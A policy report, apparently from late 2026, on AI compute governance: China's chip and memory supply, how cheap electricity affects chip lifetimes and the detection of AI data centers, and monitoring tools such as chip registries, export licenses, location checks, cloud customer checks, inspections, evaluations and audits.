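Memory is the main bottleneck. Most leading AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right next to the processor. Chinese companies bought about 13 million of these stacks before US export controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is only starting to mass-produce its own.

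Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, and the rest will rely on stockpiled or smuggled parts. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its computing output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

Analysts disagree about how many AI processors China can make. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, and McGuire suspects that it struggles to make good AI chips in large numbers. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, however, estimates that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend processors a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. Many of those processors couldn't become finished chips without enough memory.

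The shortage could ease by 2030. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, China makes 18 times as much high-bandwidth memory as in 2026, and Huawei produces 12 million to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That would be only 12–18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

China has far more electricity than Huawei's AI chips need. A CloudMatrix draws about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, so Huawei's entire 2026 output would draw about 2.2 gigawatts at that rate. Running those chips all year would use less than 0.2% of the 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours that China generated in 2025 (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*).

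### What does this mean for export controls?

If electricity in China became free, the country would have no more chips than before. Cheap power therefore does little to weaken an export control that limits how many chips a country can get.

Cheap electricity does more to weaken a control that limits only the performance of each chip than one that also limits how many can be sold. McGuire notes that an H200 has over six times the processing power of an H20. If a rule banned the H200 but allowed unlimited sales of the H20, buyers could use six or more H20s in place of each H200. They would have to pay for more hardware, networking and electricity, but cheap power would offset part of the extra cost. Regulators should therefore limit the total computing power a country can buy as well as the speed of each chip.

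Loosening the chip export controls would also matter more because China has abundant power. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced plans to allow H200 sales to China. McGuire estimates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make in a year until at least 2028 or 2029. If each chip needs roughly 1.3 kilowatts, as an H100 does, they would draw about 4 gigawatts. Many countries would struggle to supply that much quickly, but it is a small amount for China. Trivium China expects the country's construction of AI data centers to speed up sharply once it solves its chip supply problems.

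A national shortage of chips doesn't rule out individual large training runs. On paper, Huawei's expected output for 2026 would supply the hardware for about 27 reference runs at once. CSIS argues that the main question is whether China can gather enough computing power for one leading developer. Li reports that a cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI processors started operating in Zhengzhou in the summer of 2026.

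Software may be a bigger obstacle than power. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, couldn't complete a run even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia chips.

### Would owners keep old chips longer?

An owner has a reason to retire a chip when it earns less than it costs to run. Cheap electricity lowers that cost, so the chip stays worth using for longer.

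Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour when new, and the rent falls 28% a year, the rate at which Cottier and colleagues assumed chips lose value. The chip and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts, and space, staff and repairs cost another 10 cents an hour.

| Price of electricity per megawatt-hour | Running cost per hour | Age when the rent no longer covers it |
|---|---|---|
| $90 | 21.7 cents | 6.8 years |
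| $50 | 16.5 cents | 7.6 years |
| $10 | 11.3 cents | 8.7 years |

Cutting the electricity price from $90 to $10 adds about two years to the chip's working life. If manufacturers sold the same number of chips every year, 29% more chips would be in use. If sales doubled every year, most chips would be new, and the extra old ones would make up less than 1% of the total. Longer working lives therefore add little computing power while sales are booming, but could add a lot once the boom ends.

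In practice, Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that companies replace chips and servers every three to six years, earlier than any age in the table. A likely reason is that a site with a fixed grid connection earns more by using its power for newer chips. A five-year-old H100 in the example would still earn 39 cents an hour, so it would be worth running elsewhere at any of the three electricity prices. Cheaper grid power wouldn't stop these early replacements unless operators could also get more of it.

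Chip shortages encourage owners to keep using older, less efficient chips. H100 rents rose in early 2026, and an owner who can rent one out for $2 an hour has little reason to scrap it to save 12 cents an hour in electricity. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that chip production is replacing power as the tightest limit on AI companies' growth, so old chips should stay in use for now.

Differences in electricity prices between countries would encourage resale. An owner about to scrap an H100 where power costs $90 could instead sell it to someone who pays $10 and could run it for two more years. In the example, the second owner would earn about $800 from the chip after running costs, and so could pay up to that much for it. At $800 each, the 32,500 chips for the reference run would cost $26 million, compared with $1.3 billion new. If power were equally cheap everywhere, the first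 owner would have less reason to sell.

This is a problem for anyone tracking chips, because a much smaller group could become able to afford a run that only a large company can afford today. The old hardware might also physically last longer in cold places. The operator in Qinghai told Zhang that the climate there extends the life of its equipment by about 20%, though the operator has an interest in promoting the location.

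A chip registry should therefore keep each chip on record until someone confirms that the owner has destroyed it, rather than dropping it after five or six years. It should also require every seller to report the buyer and the chip's new location. Bulk sales to places with very cheap electricity deserve the closest checks, because old chips stay useful there the longest.

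## Could inspectors still find large AI sites from their use of power?

Inspectors could still find most large AI sites if electricity became cheap, because a chip gives off the same heat whatever its power costs. Sites below about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, are much harder to find, according to the best public evidence. Cheap power would slow a search, mainly because inspectors would have to rule out more of the other large power users. Training runs spread over many sites and more efficient chips are probably bigger problems.

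### Heat and the equipment that removes it

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, because the chip moves nothing and stores almost no energy, and the signals that leave the building carry away almost none. The reference run's 42 megawatts of electricity therefore become 42 megawatts of heat, about as much as 28,000 household space heaters produce. If the operator removed this heat only by evaporating water, the site would need about 1,500 tonnes a day.

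Cooling equipment usually sits outside the building, so an outsider can use it to estimate a site's power. Epoch AI counts the cooling units in a satellite image, estimates each unit's capacity from features such as the number and width of its fans, and allows for heat that doesn't come from the computing equipment. At one building of a Google data center in Omaha, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit document.

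The method can also produce large errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

Cooling can also help separate AI buildings from ordinary ones. Modern AI servers tend to use more than ten times as much power in the same space as the industry average, so they need more cooling. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a campus with three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. One zone had far fewer cooling towers than the others, so they concluded that its buildings probably don't hold powerful AI chips. Water vapor above a tower and colored blurs around the fans suggested that some of the other buildings were running.

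Estimating the number of chips from heat is less precise. Cottier and Bye estimate that the running buildings hold 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

### What records and images can show

| Evidence | What it can show | What it usually can't show | Whose cooperation it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility records | Size of the load and how steady it is | What the customer does with the power | The utility's |
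| Satellite images | Cooling equipment, backup generators, substations, construction dates | Chips, their users and what they compute | Nobody's |
| Images from aircraft or drones | The same features in finer detail | The same | The country that controls the airspace |
| Permits | Planned buildings and generators, address, often the owner | Whether the plans have changed | The local authority's, unless it publishes them |

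A data center appears in utility records as a high load that barely changes between day and night. Cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses, telephone exchanges and many factories look similar.

More frequent power readings could reveal whether a site is training AI. During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the site's power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on a whole facility's power supply could pick up this rhythm. The method detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, and raised a false alarm for 1% of sites that were running finished models instead. It needs at least two readings a second, whereas utilities typically record a customer's use every 15 minutes to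 an hour.

The result comes entirely from simulated data, and other loads with a similar rhythm also trigger the detector. An inspector would need to know about a site before installing the meter, so the method is more useful for classifying sites than for finding them.

### How much AI computing has Epoch AI located?

Epoch AI's catalog is the best public test of how much images and documents can reveal about large AI sites. It started in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, and has since grown to 99, with a total capacity of 20.4 gigawatts.

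The share of the world's AI computing that the catalog covers has also grown quickly. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an early version that located 15% of the 20.2 million AI chips then in existence. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, gives 27% of computing capacity for July 2026. By December 3, Epoch AI's own estimate had reached 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. That figure depends on a separate estimate of how many chips manufacturers have sold.

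The missing half isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI starts with the largest sites and mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. Epoch AI also acknowledges that many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing.

But the catalog isn't a good test of whether anyone could find a secret site, because the search usually starts with a company announcement, a news story or another database. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers looked through images of the county and recognized the buildings because they resembled an Amazon site in Indiana. Without that report, they would have had to search a whole country. They do sometimes find sites by accident, as when they were looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park and came across new ones belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

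### Why detection gets harder below 10 megawatts

Koopmanschap and Barten looked at how the visible signs of a data center change as it gets smaller. They used a round figure of one kilowatt per H100-equivalent, slightly less than an H100 server draws per GPU.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Other users with a similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large university campuses |
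| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses |
| 100 | 100 kilowatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of mid-size businesses |

They conclude that sites of about 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them, but that smaller sites are much harder to detect. The main reason is cooling. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they normally serve big buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A 10-megawatt AI site can fit into about 2,000 square meters, so a row of towers beside it looks odd. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital.

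The direct evidence for the 10-megawatt figure comes from a satellite image classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that level. Those four were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the sample provides little evidence about sites between about 3 and 10 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten don't give the number of sites above 10 megawatts, which greatly affects how much weight a perfect score deserves. If there were ten, a classifier that normally finds 74% of such sites would have a 5% chance of finding them all. With 100 sites, a classifier would need to normally find 97% to have the same chance. False alarms could also be common, because the detection rate doesn't count them.

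Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the figure rests on a single analysis, which shows that detection is possible at 10 megawatts but doesn't establish the smallest site anyone could find. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than researchers using public data can.

Inspectors can be less confident of finding a site of any size if someone is deliberately hiding it. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. To set an upper limit on the size of a hidden site, they use Epoch AI's data on chip ownership, which links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to a particular company. They expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. This limit is very loose, since a million H100s in one place would draw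 over a gigawatt.

A site near the 10-megawatt line, with 10,000 H100s, could still complete the reference run in about 290 days. A site with 1,000 could reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, in about a month. The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities is over 600 times lower than the number at which detection starts to get hard. Governments couldn't enforce that limit with satellites and would have to rely on chip records, inspections and informants.

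Large AI sites will get harder to detect as chips improve, because more efficient chips produce less heat for the same computation and so need less cooling equipment. If efficiency keeps improving by 40% a year, a 10-megawatt site that holds 10,000 H100-equivalents today could hold about 54,000 in five years, enough to complete the reference run in less than two months.

### More large users mean more false alarms

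Cheap electricity would attract other businesses that use a lot of power around the clock. Scher and colleagues note that aluminum smelters and desalination plants have power needs comparable to those of large data centers, and that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that serve them. A smelter is fairly easy to tell apart from a data center, but a cryptocurrency mine is harder because it also houses many computers that give off heat.

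Inspectors already have many sites to consider. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide. That was probably an undercount, and the number is likely higher now. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) track over 1,000 facilities in China alone, averaging roughly 24 megawatts. They also found that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, so an inspector there wouldn't have a reliable list to start from.

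An invented example shows why the number of other users matters. Suppose a country has 10 undeclared AI sites above 10 megawatts and 400 other large, steady users of power. Inspectors have a test that flags 90% of the AI sites and wrongly flags 10% of the others. They then visit every site it flags.

| Other large users | AI sites flagged | Other sites flagged | Chance that a flagged site is AI |
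|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 9 | 40 | 18% |
| 1,200 | 9 | 120 | 7% |
| 4,000 | 9 | 400 | 2% |

The test is equally good in all three rows, and inspectors who visit every flagged site find nine of the ten AI sites. But they need 49 visits in the first row and 409 in the last. If they can make only 50 visits and choose from the flagged sites at random, they will find about one AI site in the last row.

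If cheap power also led to more undeclared AI sites, the percentages would fall less. If both groups tripled, for example, the chance would stay at 18%, though inspectors would have to make three times as many visits.

A second source of evidence can rule out many wrongly flagged sites. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend combining satellite images with power records because a building that looks ordinary may still draw an unusual amount of power, and vice versa. Suppose the test in the example uses images, and inspectors then check the flagged sites against power records. If this second check is just as accurate and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, the 409 flagged sites in the last row fall to about 48, of which eight are AI. The second check would make up for nearly all of a tenfold increase in other users, though it would also miss one more AI site.

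### On-site power and less efficient chips

A site that generates all its own power has no utility record for inspectors to use as a second check. Developers already build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection, and cheap on-site power would encourage more of them to stay off the grid permanently.

But large power plants are also visible. According to TechSpot, Epoch AI's researchers used public satellite images to identify the batteries and gas turbines for xAI's Colossus 2 site. The turbines were across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because xAI expected faster approval there.

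Most power plants also give off more heat than the chips they supply. A gas turbine typically turns 35–40% of its fuel's energy into electricity, so a plant that supplies the reference run's 42 megawatts gives off another 63 to 78 megawatts as heat. A geothermal plant usually converts less than 20% of the heat it takes from the ground, so it would give off at least 168 megawatts of waste heat for the same run. An enhanced geothermal site might leave few public records but still need a lot of cooling equipment. If a plant that size has no transmission line to the grid, an inspector can infer that a large user is close by.

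Losing utility records is a bigger problem for sites of a few megawatts, where satellite images help less and power use might have been the best clue.

Cheap power could also make sites easier to find if it led operators to use less efficient chips. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's Horinger site uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100-equivalent, compared with about 0.8 at Colossus 2. A developer using Huawei's chips would therefore reach 10 megawatts with about 4,800 H100-equivalents, rather than the 12,000 it could have with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2. This helps inspectors only if the operator has no better chips available or doesn't mind being found.

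### Training runs spread over several sites

In the simplest form of distributed training, each site has a copy of the model and trains it on different data. The sites keep the copies identical by exchanging their changes, usually after every training step, which requires very fast connections. Newer methods let the sites train for longer between exchanges, so slower connections are enough.

Google has already spread the chips for one model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, across several data centers. Scher and Thiergart cite outside estimates that it used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or about 49,000 to 78,000 in total.

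The evidence for distances beyond the 50 miles that EPRI reported is weaker. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a network that opened in December 2025 and connects 40 cities. The network is reportedly 98% as efficient as a single data center, but this doesn't show that anyone has trained a frontier model on it. Joining a few huge sites with private fiber is also very different from joining dozens of small ones. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart described most of the progress on the newer methods as small-scale research, though they expected large runs to become feasible.

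In their example, a developer could split a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. An inspector who looked only for sites above 10 megawatts would miss all 20. They think a government determined to break an agreement would split the run even if doing so cost 30% more than using a single site.

The reference run would need even fewer sites. If splitting it across sites required 30% more chips, it would take about 42,000 H100s. These would fit in nine sites, each with fewer than 5,000 chips and below 10 megawatts.

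A developer with nine sites has nine chances of being caught. If inspectors had a 10% chance of finding each site, and the chances were independent, they would have a 61% chance of finding at least one, or 96% if the chance for each site were 30%. The real chances probably aren't independent, because one developer's sites may look alike, so inspectors who miss one may miss them all. Finding one site also wouldn't automatically lead inspectors to the others, though its network connections, staff and purchase records might help.

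### Should inspectors look for buildings or chips?

Scher and Thiergart prefer to track chips partly because of distributed training, but also because most data centers don't do AI work, and no country would want foreign inspectors to visit those that run classified government networks. They would still monitor data center construction, which they think might be enough for domestic regulation, because companies are less likely than a hostile government to build secret sites.

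*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for hidden data centers as a separate task from checking known ones. It proposes six main methods of verification. Three rely on technical devices, and three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The three that rely on people can all help to find hidden sites, and governments could start using them soonest. But Baker and colleagues admit that it is unclear how well these methods would work, since that depends on things like how many people know about a secret project and how loyal they are. The paper classifies satellite images and public information as "less robust" supplements.

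Both papers therefore give images and power use a supporting role. That seems right for an agreement between rival governments, but too pessimistic for domestic oversight of large companies, which could hardly hide a 100-megawatt site and usually announce it.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that if governments could track every new chip from the factory to a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement began. This would make false alarms much easier to tolerate, because a country that might refuse 409 inspections every year could plausibly agree to them once.

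## Which ways of monitoring AI do not depend on the price of energy?

Tracking chips from the factory, checking who rents them, inspecting known data centers and auditing developers would all work about as well if electricity were nearly free. But smugglers evade some of these methods, engineers haven't finished building others, and nearly all depend on companies or foreign governments that may not want to help.

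### The companies that make AI chips

Very few companies can make the parts of an advanced AI chip. ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. TSMC uses them to produce almost all of the world's most advanced processors. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit. Koopmanschap and Barten find that no other company comes close to TSMC's packaging scale or to the proportion of its chips that work. China is building its own supply chain, but it still produces only a few percent as much computing power.

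Inspectors could count nearly all new AI chips at a few factories, and governments could halt production if the counting failed. Cheap electricity wouldn't change this, because it doesn't help a newcomer build a lithography machine. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have taken decades to mature.

### Tracking new chips

In a chip registry, the manufacturer would record each chip's identity at the factory. The companies that test, package and sell the chip would then report every transfer until someone installs it in a data center that inspectors can visit. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a strict version, in which governments normally refuse any transfer out of the system and stop production at factories they can't track.

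A registry would need cooperation from chipmakers, resellers and the governments that host the factories. It is still a proposal, though seven of the eight international plans that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include a registry.

Even small gaps in a chip registry would matter. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to be equivalent to 23 million H100s. If the registry lost track of 1% of that, the missing chips could carry out seven reference runs at once. The registry would have to account for 99.86% of the output to keep the missing chips below what one run needs. This is a worst case, since the missing chips would probably end up with many different owners.

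Chips sold before the registry began are a bigger gap. Barnett thinks they are considerably harder to track than new ones, partly because smuggled chips leave no formal records. Governments might also stockpile chips before an agreement starts, or keep inspectors out of military data centers. Cheap power would add to the work of tracking old chips, because they would stay in use longer and pass through more owners.

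### Export licenses

To export a controlled chip, a seller applies to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and names the buyer and destination. Officials can refuse the application, approve it or set conditions, and may later visit the buyer. These checks depend on honest sellers and on host governments that let the officials in.

The United States widened its chip export controls in November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers. They also need one for chips meant for a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) says the aim is to stop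 companies from using remote computing to get around limits on chip shipments.

Licensing can fail because sellers and officials may not know who the buyer really is. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of diverting Nvidia chips to China. In late 2023, three weeks after the United States blocked chip sales to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, a new Singapore entity took ownership of Megaspeed. Four days later, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a cloud provider. The company had no customers and ended the year with $5.7 million in cash, yet it went on to buy billions of dollars' worth of chips, which sellers could supply without a license because it was Singaporean on paper.

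Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in December 2026 that he hadn't known about the diversion at the time. Whatever investigators conclude about what he knew, McGuire thinks the case shows the risk of leaving enforcement to private companies.

The total amount of smuggling is uncertain. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If all were as fast as H100s, they could do nearly 14 reference runs at once. Customs records offer a partial check. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over those two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion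 of exports. At $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, the difference would pay for about 80,000 chips. Smuggling isn't the only possible explanation for the gap, because countries can record the same trade differently.

Licensing also takes staff. CSET's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) points to staff shortages and licensing delays at BIS in April, before the new rule added five countries to its workload. If only a few countries had cheap power, BIS would probably receive more applications for those countries, but officials would assess each one the same way.

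### Checking where chips are

A location check can show whether a chip went where it was licensed to go. The most promising kind measures how long the chip takes to answer a signal from a trusted server. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 5 milliseconds, the signal has covered at most 1,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within 500 kilometers. An answer from Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometers away, would take at least 26 milliseconds. A smuggler can delay the answer but can't do much to speed it up. The chip must also sign its answers with a secret key, or another device in Singapore could reply for it.

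Tavenner interviewed Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a Georgetown University research center, about a report that compared timed signals with four other ways to check a chip's location: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections and inventory software. The CSET researchers wanted a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only timed signals and physical inspections met all four criteria. Physical inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any of the more than 10 million scenarios the researchers simulated, but they still recommend inspections for following up on suspicious results.

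Timed signals depend on the chip designer to supply the software and on owners to connect the chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called mandatory tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia, a member of the association, had privately said it could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026). Foster cosponsors the tracking bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, so his account isn't conclusive. It is consistent with IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, which finds that a software-only version seems feasible and relatively cheap.

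Foster's bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location checks for exported AI chips. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several acceptable methods, including on-site audits, timed signals, and certifications from American companies that keep control of their chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on March 26, 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers (Bloomberg Government, *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, 2026). In July, it was due to go into the Senate's version of the annual defense bill (Office of Senator Jim Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride*, 2026). Congress had not passed it by early December.

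The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement and lets it choose the method, so audits are optional. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill describes the audit option only as "periodic". An owner might therefore have time to move chips before an audit. Rehman isn't a lawyer, but the objection is sound, and lawmakers could fix the problem by specifying surprise visits.

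None of the three cases of cheap electricity affects location checks, because a signal's travel time doesn't depend on the price of power. The main weakness of these checks is that a chip's location doesn't reveal its user. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

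### Customer checks by cloud companies

Before renting out a large cluster, a cloud company can verify the customer's identity, owners and stated purpose. It can then add up the customer's chip-hours and alert a regulator when the total passes a set fraction of the legal threshold. It doesn't need to read the customer's code or data to do this.

Providers already keep most of these records for billing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari rates using existing records as possible now and full customer checks as achievable soon. Software can also identify training from measurements such as power use and network traffic. In one set of tests it was 95% accurate across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work.

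A customer can avoid being reported by using several providers. Suppose each provider must report anyone who uses 7 million chip-hours, a tenth of the reference run. A developer that split the run evenly among 11 providers would use about 6.4 million at each, and no provider would have to report it. To catch this, a regulator has to add up each customer's use across providers. Customer checks also miss developers that own their data centers.

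President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required American cloud companies to verify foreign customers. The November export rule gives data centers a new reason to find out where a customer's parent company has its headquarters. Cheap electricity could make these checks harder, because small providers could earn money from old chips and regulators would have more companies to supervise. If cheap power were available in only a few countries, many of those providers would be abroad.

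### Limits built into chips

A chip could enforce a compute limit itself. A regulator would issue a digitally signed license for a certain amount of computing, and the chip would verify the signature, count down as it worked and stop when the allowance ran out. Chip designers would have to build this in, and the countries involved would have to trust the design.

Ansari compares three designs:

- Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip, each able to switch off essential circuits. Ten thousand blocks of 40,000 transistors would take up 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. There is no single part to disable, but the blocks have no protective enclosure.
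- A separate processor in a tamper-proof case that checks everything going in and out of the AI chip. It is easier to protect, but it is a single point of failure and might slow the chip down.
- The counters that H100s already have for operations, memory use and power. These are the cheapest option and the easiest to cheat, because their designers meant them for debugging.

None of these mechanisms is ready for enforcing a law or treaty. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get them into enough chips. If work started now, enough chips would have them between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Chips without them would stay in use for years afterward, and cheap electricity would extend that period somewhat.

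### Inspecting declared sites

Inspectors at a known data center need to establish that the chips really did the work the operator declared and had no time left for anything else.

Inspectors can check the declared work by repeating a sample of it. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model and records the data used between copies. Inspectors randomly choose some of the segments between saved copies, re-run them on a separate cluster that both sides trust, and compare the results. If the developer has falsified a share f of the segments, the chance of catching at least one by checking n segments is 1 − (1 − f)^n. With 5% falsified, checking 60 segments gives a 95% chance.

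The sample can be small. If the reference run had 10,000 equal segments, re-running 60 of them would take 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 17 days on 1,000 H100s. But the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, and Baker and colleagues list testing for fake code and data as an unsolved problem.

Inspectors check for undeclared work by comparing the declared total with what the site could have done. The reference run's 32,500 chips produce 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 40% utilization. An operator that claimed 30% utilization could declare only 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP and hide 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP of other training, more than twice the EU's threshold. Baker and colleagues therefore want better estimates of the highest utilization a site could reach. They also propose power sensors and devices that record the traffic between chips, both of which inspectors could add to existing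 sites.

If an operator can't prove what its chips are doing, inspectors can have it switch them off and can then check that they stay off. This is reliable but expensive, and governments are more likely to accept inspections that let permitted work continue.

The price of electricity makes little difference to inspection, since the sensors measure watts. At a site with its own power plant, inspectors would have to install a meter instead of relying on the utility's. Inspectors need permission from the operator and the host government, and both will worry about stolen secrets. Inspectors can visit now, but Baker and colleagues say that many of the supporting technologies don't exist yet or need much more testing.

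### Why known chips are easier to control

Koopmanschap and Barten expect supply tracking and the monitoring of known chips to keep working as dangerous models come to need less computing, but they expect the search for hidden sites to get much harder. A registry lists each chip separately, so it shows a cluster of 100 chips as clearly as one of 100,000. At monitored sites, inspectors can always cut the power.

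Costs would still rise, because more companies and countries could break the rules. Secret chip factories might also become feasible eventually, though Koopmanschap and Barten expect them to remain easier to find than secret data centers.

The argument seems right about the technology, but it assumes that governments have put the system in place and that it works. It doesn't cover legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Even good monitoring of known chips doesn't reveal how many unknown ones exist.

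### Revenue and research spending

A revenue test is simple to apply because a regulator can check the revenue a company reports against its audited accounts. California and New York already use one for the stricter duties they place on AI developers. The test's main weakness is that a well-funded new developer may have no revenue.

A test based on research spending would cover that developer. It would count salaries, experiments and computing, whether or not the company sold anything. Michigan's pending bill includes a similar test of a developer's spending on compute over twelve months. But companies would have some freedom to decide what counts as AI research, and could move costs to affiliates or accept discounted chips from investors.

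Electricity prices don't affect a revenue test much, and they barely affect a spending test. Cottier and colleagues' estimates suggest that energy is at most 6% of development costs. On that estimate, if electricity had been free, a developer that spent $1 billion would still have spent at least $940 million.

### Testing what models can do

In a capability evaluation, testers give a model tasks related to a particular danger, such as steps in a cyberattack, and compare its score with a level set in advance. If the model reaches that level, the developer has to add safeguards or delay the release. The EU AI Act requires evaluations for models with systemic risk.

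Testers need the developer's cooperation, ideally including access to the model before release and without its safeguards. Even then, they can miss abilities, because a test can only confirm those that someone thought to look for. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3 scored almost zero in arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, when performance jumped. A model may also do much better once a user gives it tools, memory or more attempts.

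Evaluations also come late. A regulator can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, but can't test the model until it is at least partly trained. Cheap electricity has almost no effect on evaluations, beyond making long tests slightly cheaper.

### Disclosures, audits and whistleblowers

Safety disclosures require the least work from governments. A developer publishes how it manages risks, reports on each new model and tells the authorities about serious incidents. The EU and California both have rules of this kind. The weakness of these disclosures is that the developer writes them itself.

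Audits are meant to solve that problem. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting independent experts interview a developer's staff and see confidential information, including its training methods and use of computing power. The auditors would compare what they find with the company's claims and publish their conclusions without revealing its secrets.

The paper defines four levels of assurance. The lowest, AAL-1, matches the best current practice and still relies heavily on what the company provides. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It gives auditors more access and covers the whole company. Auditors could rule out serious deception at AAL-4, but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet.

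An auditor paid by the company it audits may be too lenient, as in other industries. Brundage and colleagues therefore want other ways to pay auditors, and an official body to oversee them. Because audit findings can go out of date within days or weeks as systems change, Brundage and colleagues also propose automated monitoring between the main reviews.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a company hides from its auditors. A government can set up a confidential channel, protect its users from dismissal or prosecution, and investigate what they report. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks.

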